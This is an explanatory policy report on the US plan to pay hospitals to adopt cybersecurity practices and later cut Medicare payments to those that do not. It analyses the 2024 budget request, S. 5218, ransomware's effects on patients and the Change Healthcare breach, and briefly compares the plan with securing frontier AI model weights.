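# Hospital cybersecurity subsidies followed by Medicare penalties, and whether the same order could secure frontier AI

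## Why did hospitals' cybersecurity become a matter for federal money?

In March 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a two-stage policy for hospital cybersecurity. The government would first pay about 2,000 high-need hospitals, most of them rural, small or serving many low-income patients, to adopt basic security practices. Later it would cut Medicare payments to hospitals that still lacked those practices. Congress has not enacted the plan. The proposal is a subsidy-first sequence, which pays organizations for a set period to adopt a practice, then penalizes those that still lack it. The same order could in principle apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, whose security failures would also hurt people outside them.

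HHS could threaten hospitals' income because nearly all of them already receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare's payment rules include many deductions for hospitals that do not do what the government wants.

### How Medicare pays hospitals

Medicare pays about 3,150 general hospitals a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, largely regardless of what the stay cost them. *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025), a guide by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists the base payment for fiscal 2026 as $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital costs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs Medicare, adjusts the base for local wages and multiplies it by a weight for the patient's diagnosis and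 treatment. A stay with a weight of 2, in a place with average wages, brings about $14,550 before any extras for teaching or for treating many poor patients. The payment does not rise if a hospital buys better security.

Each year CMS raises the base payment by the market basket increase, a forecast of the rise in hospitals' costs, less an adjustment for productivity. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) sets out a market basket increase of 3.2 percent and an adjustment of 0.9 points for fiscal 2027, which leaves a raise of 2.3 percent. A hospital that fails to report data on the quality of its care loses a quarter of the market basket increase. One that fails to make proper use of electronic health records loses three-quarters, under CMS's *Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals and Critical Access Hospitals* (2026). In 2027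 the penalty for failing on records would be 2.4 points, or about $160 on a standard stay, so the hospital's base payment would stay about the same while its costs rose by about 3 percent.

Medicare also cuts base payments by up to 3 percent for hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often, and cuts payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the most preventable harms, such as falls and infections. Medicare was thus routinely cutting hospitals' payments over their conduct long before anyone proposed doing so for cybersecurity.

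Medicare pays small remote hospitals under different rules. A critical access hospital has at most 25 beds and is normally more than 35 miles by road from the next hospital, though states could waive the distance rule until 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Payment for Rural or Geographically Isolated Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 1,378 of them. Medicare pays these hospitals 101 percent of the cost of treating its patients, or 100 percent if they fail to meet its electronic records requirements. The average one received $9 million from Medicare in 2023, based on figures in MedPAC's *Critical Access Hospitals Payment System* (2024), so it would lose roughly $90,000 a year by failing. Because Medicare's payments are based on costs, they also cover part of the price of a new firewall, in proportion to Medicare's share of the hospital's costs. The hospital still has to pay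 upfront and recover the rest elsewhere.

The electronic records program already has a small security component. A hospital must attest, in its own signed statement, that it has analyzed the risks to its electronic data. Beginning in 2026, under CMS's *FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025), it must also attest that it manages those risks. The hospital answers "Yes" on a web form, and CMS does not score which safeguards it has.

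### Why poorer hospitals spend little on security

Hospitals differ widely in what they can afford. Their operating margin across all payers was 6.5 percent in fiscal 2024, but only 1.5 percent in the most rural counties, according to MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026). A quarter of hospitals had margins below −2 percent, and another quarter had margins above 12 percent. These figures exclude critical access hospitals. One-time repayments for drugs also raised the 2024 margins. MedPAC attributes about half of the improvement over 2023 to them, and the most rural group lost money in 2023. A hospital with a 1.5 percent margin keeps $1.5 million of every $100 million it takes in, and that money has to cover scanners and roof repairs as well as security.

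Attackers usually get in through fraudulent emails or known flaws in widely used software. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay write that hospitals are exposed to both because their large staffs exchange email all day without looking out for fraud, and their old applications may go too long without updates. Fixing this takes people as well as money. KFF Health News reported in *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* that Johnson Memorial Health in Franklin, Indiana, discovered an attack on October 1, 2021, and that its small technology team spent months on the recovery.

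The argument for public money depends on the harm to patients when a hospital's computers fail. Thin margins alone would not justify it, because many businesses are short of money and the government does not buy their software.

### What ransomware does to patients

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization out of its systems until it pays. The most detailed evidence on its effects in hospitals comes from the same three health economists. They built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals. They then linked the database to the claims of every patient in traditional Medicare, the part of the program in which the government pays providers directly.

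Nothing the economists could observe about a hospital predicted when it would be attacked, so they compared attacked hospitals with others from five weeks before an attack was discovered to about five weeks after. They chose comparison hospitals in the same state but in a different regional market, because a nearby hospital would take in the victim's patients and distort the result. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals that were themselves attacked later as the comparison group.

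In the first week, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25 percent, depending on whether the care was emergency, inpatient or outpatient. Medicare revenue fell further, by 19 to 41 percent, because hospitals could not perform some services. Outpatient imaging revenue fell 44 percent, and ambulance arrivals fell 26 percent. Patient numbers recovered within about three weeks.

McGlave and colleagues measured deaths among patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack. This was sensible because a hospital in crisis can turn away new patients, which changes the mix of people it treats. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Its abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that in-hospital deaths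 among these patients rose by 34 to 38 percent.

In the earlier draft, the estimated rise in deaths depended on the comparison group. Compared with other hospitals in the state, the rise was 21 percent, or 0.77 percentage points, and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, it was 36 percent. Two other results in the draft suggest that the effect is real. The rise was larger (36 to 55 percent) in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, and it remained when the two biggest attacks were excluded. It was also larger among Black patients, at 62 to 73 percent. However, the economists found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died may have had little time left to live.

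The measured death toll from ransomware is modest, which matters if those deaths are used to justify federal spending. SecureWorld (2024), a security news site, reported an estimate from an earlier version of the study that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance, and attacks on health care providers more than doubled in frequency over the period.

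The harm also spreads to hospitals that were not attacked. Emergency visits across the regional market did not fall during an attack, so neighboring hospitals took in nearly all the patients the victim could not treat. The economists found no rise in deaths at those neighbors. Only about 4 percent of hospitals suffered an attack between 2016 and 2021, but those attacks affected one hospital market in four.

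McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66 percent of a year's total. If 4 percent of hospitals suffer an attack in six years, the chance in any one year is about 0.7 percent, and the expected loss of revenue is about $10,000 a year. This rough estimate omits ransoms, repairs, investigations and lawsuits, and it uses the attack rate from a period that began in 2016. But even if the expected loss were ten times as large, a hospital that considered only its own revenue would not hire one experienced security engineer. Patient deaths and crowding at neighboring hospitals affect its finances only through lawsuits and reputation, if at all. Economists call such harms externalities, and they are the standard reason for a government to subsidize a precaution or require it.

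The hospitals that suffered attacks were busier than others and less often rural, so the poorest hospitals were not the typical victims. This finding fits poorly with a plan that pays poor and rural hospitals first. The better reasons to start with them are that they cannot pay for security themselves and that a remote hospital may have no neighbor close enough to take its patients. The second reason is an inference, since the study's averages give the most weight to busy hospitals.

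### The December 2023 concept paper

HHS set out its plan to combine money with penalties in a concept paper on December 6, 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS releases cybersecurity strategy health care sector* (2023). It was responding to a rise in large health data breaches. Reports of these breaches rose from 369 in 2018 to 712 in 2022, and reports of those involving ransomware rose by 278 percent, according to JD Supra's *HHS Releases Cybersecurity Concept*. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, later dominated the debate, but it happened more than two months after the concept paper came out.

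The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine went through the four steps of the strategy in Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Reveals Strategy for Healthcare Cybersecurity* (2023):

1. HHS would publish voluntary cybersecurity performance goals, so that hospitals facing a pile of overlapping standards would know what to do first.
2. It would ask Congress for money and new authority. One program would cover the upfront cost of the essential goals for high-need hospitals, and another would encourage all hospitals to meet the enhanced goals. Financial consequences for hospitals would form part of the same step.
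3. It would turn the goals into enforceable standards, through Medicare and Medicaid (the joint federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes) and through the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA binds covered entities, meaning health care providers, health plans and claims clearinghouses, and also their business associates, the companies that handle health information for them. HHS also wanted higher fines and money for audits.
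4. It would expand a "one-stop shop" inside the department where hospitals could get technical help, such as scans for weaknesses, and support during an attack.

HHS was vague about where the money would come from. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the department to impose the financial consequences through mechanisms it already had, and named the electronic records program as a likely one.

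### The performance goals

HHS took the first step in January 2024 with a list of ten essential and ten enhanced goals. The essential ones are a floor of minimum safeguards against common weaknesses, while the enhanced ones are for organizations ready for more advanced practices, as Alston & Bird's *HHS Issues Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2024) explains. In plain words, the essential goals ask a hospital to:

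- fix known flaws in its software
- protect its email against fraud and malicious attachments
- require multifactor authentication
- train staff in basic security
- encrypt sensitive data
- cut off access promptly when people leave
- prepare a basic plan for responding to an attack
- give every user a separate login
- keep administrators' accounts apart from ordinary ones
- set security requirements for vendors

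The enhanced goals ask it to:

- keep an inventory of its devices and software
- set up a way to learn of flaws in vendors' products
- have vendors report attacks and breaches to it
- test its own defenses
- act quickly on what the tests find
- detect and respond to the methods attackers currently use
- divide its network into segments
- collect activity logs in one place
- maintain and rehearse organization-wide response plans
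- keep systems in a secure, consistent configuration

Multifactor authentication, from the essential list, requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. Network segmentation, from the enhanced list, limits the damage an intruder can do once inside. If the billing office and the infusion pumps are on separate segments, with controls on the traffic between them, an intruder on a billing clerk's computer cannot move directly to the pumps.

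HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, describes the essential goals as relatively low-cost. Part of the reason hospitals would still need a subsidy to meet them is probably that security products cost more to install and maintain than to buy. For example, a hospital has to install multifactor authentication on every system, including old ones that may not support it, and keep it working for staff who log in dozens of times a shift.

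The goals were voluntary, but HHS deputy secretary Andrea Palm said at their release that the department was looking to propose enforceable standards informed by them (quoted in America's Essential Hospitals, *ASPR Releases Voluntary Health Care Cybersecurity Goals*).

### A similar problem at AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It most needs to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The developer pays the whole cost of protecting the weights. If a criminal group or a hostile government steals them, the developer loses some of its commercial lead, but much of the harm falls on the people the thief then attacks with the model's help. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend, as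 a hospital does, to spend less on security than the public would want.

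## What did the 2024 proposals offer and threaten?

HHS's December 2023 concept paper proposed payments and penalties for hospitals but gave no amounts. The Biden administration supplied them in its fiscal 2025 budget request on March 11, 2024, less than three weeks after the attack on Change Healthcare. Under the request, hospitals would receive $1.3 billion over four years, and those without basic security could lose a full year's increase in Medicare rates. Six months later, two Democratic senators put a milder version into a bill.

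### The budget request

A president's budget is only a set of proposals. Spending decisions are up to Congress, as CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, reminded its members. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Highlights of the Administration’s FY 2025 Budget* sets out the schedule that Congress would have had to enact:

- **Fiscal 2027 and 2028:** Medicare would pay $800 million to about 2,000 high-need hospitals to adopt essential practices.
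- **Fiscal 2029 and 2030:** Medicare would pay $500 million to help all hospitals adopt enhanced practices. Hospitals that still lacked the essential ones could lose up to 100 percent of the market basket increase.
- **From fiscal 2031:** Hospitals would need the enhanced practices too. Those that fell short could lose up to 1 percent of their base payments on top of the market basket increase.

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so the first money would have been available in October 2026 and the first penalties would have started in October 2028. Hospitals would have had a grace period of about four and a half years from the announcement.

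HHS drew on existing programs for both the subsidies and the penalties. Fierce Healthcare reported that the department modeled the subsidy program on earlier ones for certified health information technology, and deputy secretary Andrea Palm described the money as help with the practices HHS had just released. The penalties would have become part of the Promoting Interoperability Program, which already penalizes hospitals over electronic records, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a nonprofit through which health organizations share threat information.

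Losing the whole increase would cut a hospital's rates, not just freeze them, because the productivity adjustment would still apply. At the fiscal 2027 figures, rates would fall by 0.9 percent while the hospital's costs rose. However, the budget set this penalty as a maximum, and CMS could presumably have started with a smaller one.

Summaries of the plan differ on whether hospitals would definitely have to adopt the enhanced practices, the second round of requirements. The Healthcare Financial Management Association describes them as mandatory from fiscal 2031, but Health-ISAC wrote only that CMS "could add" them to the required list from that year. A hospital planning its spending in 2024 would have been more certain that the essential practices would be required than that the enhanced ones would be.

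Critical access hospitals would have faced much smaller penalties. They could have lost at most 1 percent of their Medicare payments, including any penalty for failing the electronic records requirements. A hospital already losing the full 1 percent over electronic records would therefore have faced no further penalty for ignoring cybersecurity.

For the essential practices, only the high-need hospitals would have received money before they faced a penalty. The other 2,500 or so general and critical access hospitals would have had to adopt those practices at their own expense or risk losing income from October 2028. They would have received subsidies before penalties only in the second round, when the sums were smaller, as the American Hospital Association's *White House releases FY 2025 budget request* (2024) pointed out. Split evenly among some 4,500 hospitals, that round's $500 million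 comes to about $110,000 each.

All of the money would have come from Medicare's Hospital Insurance Trust Fund, which pays for inpatient care. The first round would have taken about $400 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the about $439 billion the fund was due to spend in fiscal 2025.

The administration estimated that the program would cost $1.348 billion over ten years, with $1.098 billion of that spent by the end of fiscal 2029. The remaining $250 million matches the second half of the payments for enhanced practices. The estimate therefore appears to include no savings from penalties, although four of the ten years came after the last subsidy. Either the administration expected nearly every hospital to comply, or it left penalties out of the estimate.

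The American Hospital Association, the industry's main lobby, supported the performance goals as long as they stayed voluntary and opposed the penalties. In its April 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Health and Human Services Budget* (2024), the association objected that Medicare would punish the victims of a crime and take money they needed for their defenses. It also called the benefit per hospital "extremely limited."

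### Who would get the money under the senators' bill

Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon, who then chaired the Finance Committee, and Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5218 on September 25, 2024. Title I of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), would impose security standards, audits and fines on the whole health care industry. Title II contains the payments to hospitals and the Medicare penalties. Warner presented the mandate and the funding as a package in the sponsors' announcement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Warner Introduce Bill to Set Strong Cybersecurity Standards* (2024), which also included a statement of support from Palm.

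The bill kept the budget's two sums and the years in which Medicare would pay them. It also defined the hospitals that could share in the first $800 million. Every critical access hospital qualifies. Any other hospital qualifies if it fits at least one of nine descriptions:

- a hospital in Puerto Rico
- a hospital run by the Indian Health Service or by a tribe
- a hospital where an unusually large share of Medicare patients also have Medicaid
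- a hospital where an unusually large share of Medicare patients get the low-income subsidy for prescription drugs
- a hospital in a rural area
- a rural referral center, which takes patients from smaller hospitals around it
- a sole community hospital, usually the only one within reach for its area
- a low-volume hospital, which admits few patients
- a small rural hospital that depends heavily on Medicare patients

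The two descriptions based on patients' incomes are badly drafted. They refer to a "disproportionate percentage" of low-income patients "across all" general hospitals "of at least 75 percent." Read literally, this could mean that three-quarters of a hospital's Medicare patients must have low incomes, a test few hospitals would meet. The senators more likely meant hospitals above the 75th percentile, meaning the top quarter. About 790 hospitals would then qualify under each description, and many would qualify under both.

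The choice matters because the bill fixes the total funding but not the number of recipients. The Senate Finance Committee's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act Section by Section Summary*, the sponsors' summary, puts the number at 2,000 rural and urban safety-net hospitals. But the critical access hospitals and the top quarter on a single measure would total about 2,170, before adding the other rural hospitals. The average payment would fall from $400,000 with 2,000 recipients to about $267,000 with 3,000.

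### Payment on request, and proof by attestation

A hospital would get its money "upon request," as a lump sum or in installments. The Secretary of HHS would decide each hospital's "proportional share," and the bill does not specify whether the share should depend on beds, revenue or need. The payment is for adopting essential practices, but Title II does not require a hospital to account for how it spent the money. A hospital that never adopts the practices would not have to return the payment and would face only the later penalty.

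To avoid the penalty, a hospital would attest, alongside its yearly report on electronic records, that it had implemented the practices on the Secretary's list. Title II provides for no inspection, so any independent check would have to come from the audits in Title I. CMS would publish the number of hospitals in each state that had not adopted the practices, but would not have to name them. Hospitals could not challenge in court the size of a payment, the standards for counting as an adopter, or the refusal of a hardship exception.

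The timing would have been tight for the first hospitals to get money. HHS would have started identifying the essential practices through formal rulemaking in fiscal 2027, the same year it started paying for them. Rulemaking involves a draft, a public comment period and a final version, so some hospitals could have been spending their subsidy before they knew the final list, with the published performance goals as their best guide. The Secretary would also have set the reporting period for each penalty year. If that period came before the penalty year, hospitals would have needed the practices in place before October 2028.

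Title I reserves its enhanced requirements for organizations whose failure would damage the national health system or national security. But Title II includes those same requirements in its definition of the enhanced practices that every hospital must adopt to keep its full Medicare payment. On a literal reading, a 40-bed rural hospital would have to meet a standard meant for the most important companies in the industry. HHS might have softened this in its rules, but the text does not guarantee that it would.

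### Hardship exceptions

The Secretary could excuse a hospital from the penalty, one year at a time, if meeting the requirement would cause significant hardship. The bill's examples are a natural disaster, a bankruptcy, poor internet connectivity and a cyber incident that seriously disrupts the processing of Medicare claims. The Secretary could also accept "any other similar situation." Thin margins are not among the examples, so a poor but solvent hospital could not count on an exception.

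No hospital could have an exception for more than five years, unless an incident had disrupted Medicare claims. A hospital could apply up to six months after the end of the reporting period, so it could wait to see whether it had met the requirement. One that got an exception every year from 2029 would pay its first penalty in fiscal 2034, seven years after the first subsidies. Critical access hospitals would have the same right to exceptions.

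### What a hospital with $50 million in base payments would lose

The bill's penalties for general hospitals have two parts. The first lowers the yearly update to Medicare rates by a number of percentage points, and the second cuts the base payment for each stay by a percentage. The sponsors' summary mentions a penalty only for hospitals that fail to adopt the enhanced practices, but the bill's penalties start two years earlier, for hospitals that fail to adopt the essential practices.

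Suppose a general hospital receives $50 million a year in Medicare base payments, which covers about 3,700 stays with a weight of 2 at the fiscal 2026 operating rate. If it qualifies as high-need and gets the average subsidy, it receives a total of $400,000 over fiscal 2027 and 2028. If it never adopts the practices, it then loses the following amounts.

| Fiscal year | Practices required by the bill | Bill: cut to the yearly update | Bill: cut to the base payment | Bill: loss | Budget request: maximum loss |
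|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Essential | 0.25 points | None | $125,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2030 | Essential | 0.50 points | 0.25% | $375,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2031 | Enhanced | 0.75 points | 0.50% | $625,000 | $2.1 million |
| 2032 | Enhanced | 1.0 points | 0.75% | $875,000 | $2.1 million |
| 2033 and after | Enhanced | 1.0 points | 1.0% | $1 million | $2.1 million |

For a hospital with $50 million in Medicare base payments, the half-point cut to the 2030 update would cost $250,000, and the quarter-percent cut to the base would cost another $125,000. The budget's maximum penalty for 2029 would be $1.6 million, or 3.2 percent of the base, using the market basket increase for fiscal 2027. From 2031, a further 1 percent would add $500,000.

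The budget's maximum penalty is almost 13 times the bill's in 2029, but only about twice as large from 2033. Over the five years, the hospital would lose $3 million under the bill and up to $9.5 million under the budget. But the bill would start cutting base payments in 2030, a year before the budget would have.

Even the bill's full penalty is smaller than one hospitals already face. At the fiscal 2027 rate of 2.4 points, this hospital would lose about $1.2 million a year for failing the electronic records requirements, compared with $1 million in 2033 for ignoring cybersecurity.

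Penalties rise most gradually for hospitals that ignore the requirements from the start, because the steps follow the calendar rather than how long each hospital has been out of compliance. A hospital that adopted the essential practices on time would pay nothing in 2029 and 2030. If it then failed to adopt the enhanced ones, its first penalty would be $625,000, the same amount that a hospital that had done nothing would pay that year.

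A hospital that took the subsidy and adopted nothing would have lost more than it received by the end of fiscal 2030, when its penalties would total $500,000. For critical access hospitals, the payment rate would fall by 0.25 percentage points in fiscal 2029, 0.50 in 2030, 0.75 in 2031 and 1 point from 2032. The average critical access hospital, which receives $9 million a year from Medicare, would lose about $22,000 in the first year and about $90,000 a year from 2032. Its penalties would not add up to the average subsidy of $400,000 until 2034.

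As in the budget, the limit of 1 percent a year would also cover penalties over electronic records.

### Simplifications in the example

The example holds base payments at $50 million, although they would normally grow with Medicare's rates and change with the number and type of patients. It also treats all $50 million as operating payments. The bill's cuts would not apply to the separate rate for capital costs, and its cut to the base payment would also exclude add-on payments such as those for teaching. The subsidy is a national average, and a hospital of this size might get more if the Secretary divided the money by revenue or beds. The market basket increase for 2029 is unknown, and each tenth of a percentage point changes the budget's maximum penalty by $50,000.

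The example also assumes that each penalty lasts only one year. The bill guarantees this by requiring CMS to ignore the cut when it calculates later payments, but for the budget request it is an assumption. If a lost update had lowered the hospital's rates permanently, a second lost update would have added to the first, and the maximum loss for 2030 would have been about $3.2 million.

The biggest complication is that the table applies only to a hospital with no other penalties. Under the bill, the cybersecurity cut cannot push the update below zero. For this limit, the update is calculated before the quality-reporting cut and the productivity adjustment, but the bill has no similar exception for the electronic records cut. A hospital that had already lost three-quarters of a 3.2 percent increase over its records would apparently have only 0.8 points left to lose, so its cybersecurity penalty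 in 2033 would be $900,000 instead of $1 million.

The same question affects the budget's figures more. The existing penalties over quality data and electronic records can add up to the whole market basket increase. The administration proposed putting the new penalty inside the records program, and the Healthcare Financial Management Association's summary doesn't make clear whether the 100 percent limit covered both. If it did, a hospital already failing the records requirements would lose only another $400,000 in 2029 by ignoring cybersecurity, a quarter of the figure in the table. Under either plan, a hospital could also face separate cuts for readmissions and preventable harms.

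### The 2026 reintroduction

S. 5218 expired with that Congress. Wyden and Warner introduced a new version on September 17, 2026. *Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity* (Gatz, 2026) describes it as providing the same $1.3 billion, with $800 million again going to rural hospitals and those serving poor urban communities. *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the bill would replace voluntary standards with tighter enforcement.

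Gatz's report gives no dates for the payments or the penalties, and the dates now matter more than the sums. Fiscal 2027, the first payment year in the 2024 bill, began two weeks after the reintroduction. If the senators kept the old schedule and Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, hospitals would have about 21 months before the first penalties in October 2028. In that time, HHS would also have to write the list of essential practices and pay out $800 million. Passage in the fall of 2024 would have given hospitals four years. Delaying every date by two years would restore the original grace period but put off the first penalty until October 2030. Meanwhile, Greig (2026), in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted*, reported that the Senate had passed a rival health care cybersecurity bill by unanimous consent around the start of October.

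## Would the plan have prevented the Change Healthcare breach?

The hospital subsidies and penalties would not have prevented the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, even if they had been in force for years. Change lacked one of the basic safeguards on HHS's list of essential goals, but it was not a hospital, and its owner could easily afford the safeguard.

### What Change did in the payment system

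Change Healthcare is a claims clearinghouse. It takes bills from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies, sends them to insurers in the form each insurer requires, and returns the insurers' responses and payments. It also checks whether a patient's insurance is valid before a pharmacist dispenses a drug. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) reports that Change handles 15 billion transactions a year, involving one in three patient records.

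UnitedHealth Group, the largest private health insurer in the US, bought Change in October 2022. Change had accumulated its networks and products over 40 years, and UnitedHealth was still replacing the old ones when the attackers broke in 16 months later.

### Nine days inside the network

The fullest public account of the break-in is *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), which UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time gave to the Senate Finance Committee on May 1, 2024. According to Witty, criminals used stolen login details on February 12 to enter a Citrix portal, which let staff reach their work computers remotely. The portal did not have multifactor authentication, so the login details were enough to get in.

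UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* describes the following days. The intruders gave themselves greater access rights until they reached the server that manages accounts across the company. They copied patient data between February 17 and 20. On February 21 they released ransomware that encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth learned of the attack only then.

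UnitedHealth immediately cut Change's connections to everyone else. It found no sign that the ransomware had spread beyond Change, but cutting the connections stopped the flow of claims. The company then rebuilt Change's data center network from scratch and restored services from backups made before the attack.

Witty decided to pay the ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. The payment could not guarantee that the data would stay private. Someone posted 22 screenshots, allegedly from the stolen files, on the dark web, where they stayed up for about a week.

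### The effect on hospitals and patients

The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals from March 9 to 12, about two and a half weeks into the outage, and nearly 1,000 responded. Ninety-four percent reported financial harm, and 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. Among the 82 percent with cash flow problems, more than a third said the outage affected over half of their revenue. Two-thirds of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse. The association lobbies for hospitals, and those in the most trouble may have been more likely to respond, so the true percentages for all hospitals could be lower.

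Much of the missing money was only delayed, but providers with little cash could not wait for it. Senators' written questions to Witty describe a Texas health center with $14 million in unpaid claims and another that closed its dental service to cover its expenses.

By March 7, 99 percent of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. Change's payment processing took longer and was still at 86 percent of its earlier level on May 1, ten weeks after the attack.

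UnitedHealth offered providers interest-free loans to cover the gap. It had trouble judging how much they needed because it could not see what other insurers owed them, and some of its early estimates were too low. According to its 2024 accounts, it lent care providers $9.03 billion because of the attack, and they had repaid $4.51 billion by the end of the year. Medicare also made emergency payments, which ended in July.

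Counting the people whose data the criminals stole took even longer. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Change was still counting when it first reported to the government on July 19, 2024, so it gave the number as 500, the minimum for a public listing. PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* reported in August 2025 that the final figure was 192.7 million. That is more than half the US population.

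### What it cost UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth estimated in 2024 that the attack had cost it about $2.5 billion, according to HealthExec's *Feds make it official*. The ransom was less than 1 percent of that. The estimate is almost twice the $1.3 billion proposed for all hospitals.

UnitedHealth could absorb the loss. It reported revenue of $400.3 billion for 2024 (UnitedHealth Group, 2025). Its profit fell to $14.4 billion, the lowest since 2019, though Healthcare Dive attributed part of the fall to weaker earnings from Medicare and Medicaid plans. Two shareholder groups have since sued, alleging that UnitedHealth ignored the security lapses that led to the attack (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*).

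The externality argument for subsidies applies less well to UnitedHealth than to hospitals. The company had ample money and bore a large part of the harm itself, yet it had left the portal unprotected.

### Why the plan would not have reached Change

Multifactor authentication might well have kept these attackers out. Senator Wyden called it "cybersecurity 101" at the hearing, as Medical Economics' *Change Healthcare CEO Witty apologizes for effects of massive cyberattack* (2024) reported. It can still fail, because criminals can trick staff into giving up the second proof of identity too. Measures such as dividing the network and detecting intruders might have limited the damage after the break-in, but HHS includes them only among its enhanced goals.

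But the subsidy and the penalty were both for hospitals. Change does not treat patients, so Medicare had no base payments to cut. Its owner, UnitedHealth, also did not need the money. It employed more than 1,300 security staff and spent about $300 million a year on security, three-quarters of the total the plan would have paid 2,000 hospitals in each of its first two years.

A rule alone would not have been enough either. UnitedHealth and Change already had policies requiring multifactor authentication on systems open to the internet. The server was an older one that staff had not yet brought up to standard. If HHS had asked Change to attest that it used multifactor authentication, an executive who had read the policy but not checked the servers could have answered "Yes" in good faith.

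Hospitals could have put some pressure on Change, because one of the essential goals is to set security requirements for vendors. A hospital could have required multifactor authentication in its contract, but it would have had no easy way to check Change's servers. It also could not have credibly threatened to leave if switching was as hard as the survey suggests.

The other part of HHS's strategy, tougher security rules under HIPAA, would have applied to Change because HIPAA covers clearinghouses. Those rules would have come without the subsidy or the Medicare penalty.

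### The hospital association's objection

The American Hospital Association saw the breach as evidence against the Medicare penalties. In its April 2024 testimony, it argued that the well-documented risk in health care came from "vulnerabilities in third-party technology, not hospitals' primary systems." It added that no organization can make itself immune to attack and that fines would weaken hospitals' defenses. It wanted Congress to address cybersecurity across the whole health care sector and the government to pursue the attackers.

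The Change attack fits this argument well. Hospitals went weeks without normal payments because of a server they did not own and could not inspect. Under the budget request, these hospitals could later have lost Medicare income for lacking safeguards that would not have kept Change running. Change itself would have paid no penalty. S. 5218 would at least have allowed hardship exceptions after such an incident.

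The breach records also support the association. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 large breaches in 2024, affecting about 242.9 million people. One hacking incident, which matches the Change breach in size, affected about 192 million of them, or 79 percent. Greig lists more recent breaches that follow the same pattern. One at the health data company Aesto exposed information on more than 9.5 million people, and one at the electronic records company CareCloud affected 3.7 million.

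### Why hospitals would still need their own defenses

Counts of stolen records are a poor measure of danger to patients. The theft of a million billing records and the shutdown of an emergency department are both breaches, but the shutdown is far more likely to kill someone. The deaths that McGlave and colleagues measured followed attacks on hospitals themselves. HHS found that ransomware aimed directly at hospitals to disrupt care was an "outsized and growing" threat, and that hospitals varied in how far they had adopted critical security features.

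The association's own cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, agreed that ransomware attacks on hospitals had become more frequent and severe. He also said hospitals "must do what they reasonably and financially can," as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *HHS unveils Cybersecurity Resiliency Landscape Analysis, as cyber attacks become more sophisticated*. Hospital systems are still settling with the government over such attacks. Lehigh Valley Health Network's settlement with HHS over a February 2023 attack was announced in October 2026, according to Fisher (2026), *Ransomware Fallout*. OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 over another attack, according to Jaeger (2026), *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*.

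A hospital that adopted the required practices would not be penalized if it was breached anyway, so the claim that Medicare would be fining victims is also overstated. The worry that penalties would take money away from defenses is more serious, but it applies mainly to hospitals that cannot afford to comply.

Hospitals also need to be able to survive a supplier's failure. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need* noted that the harm varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its backup vendors and its reliance on Change. UnitedHealth now advises clients to have at least two alternative channels for their claims. HHS's goals include plans for responding to an attack, but they do not specifically include lining up a second clearinghouse or holding enough cash to cover a month without payments.

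The objection therefore works against a plan that covers only hospitals. It does not show that hospitals should be exempt.

### Title I of S. 5218

The first title of Wyden and Warner's bill addressed this gap by applying to every covered entity and business associate. Wyden had argued after the hearing that "the bigger the company the more significant your responsibilities" (Bloomberg Government, *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*).

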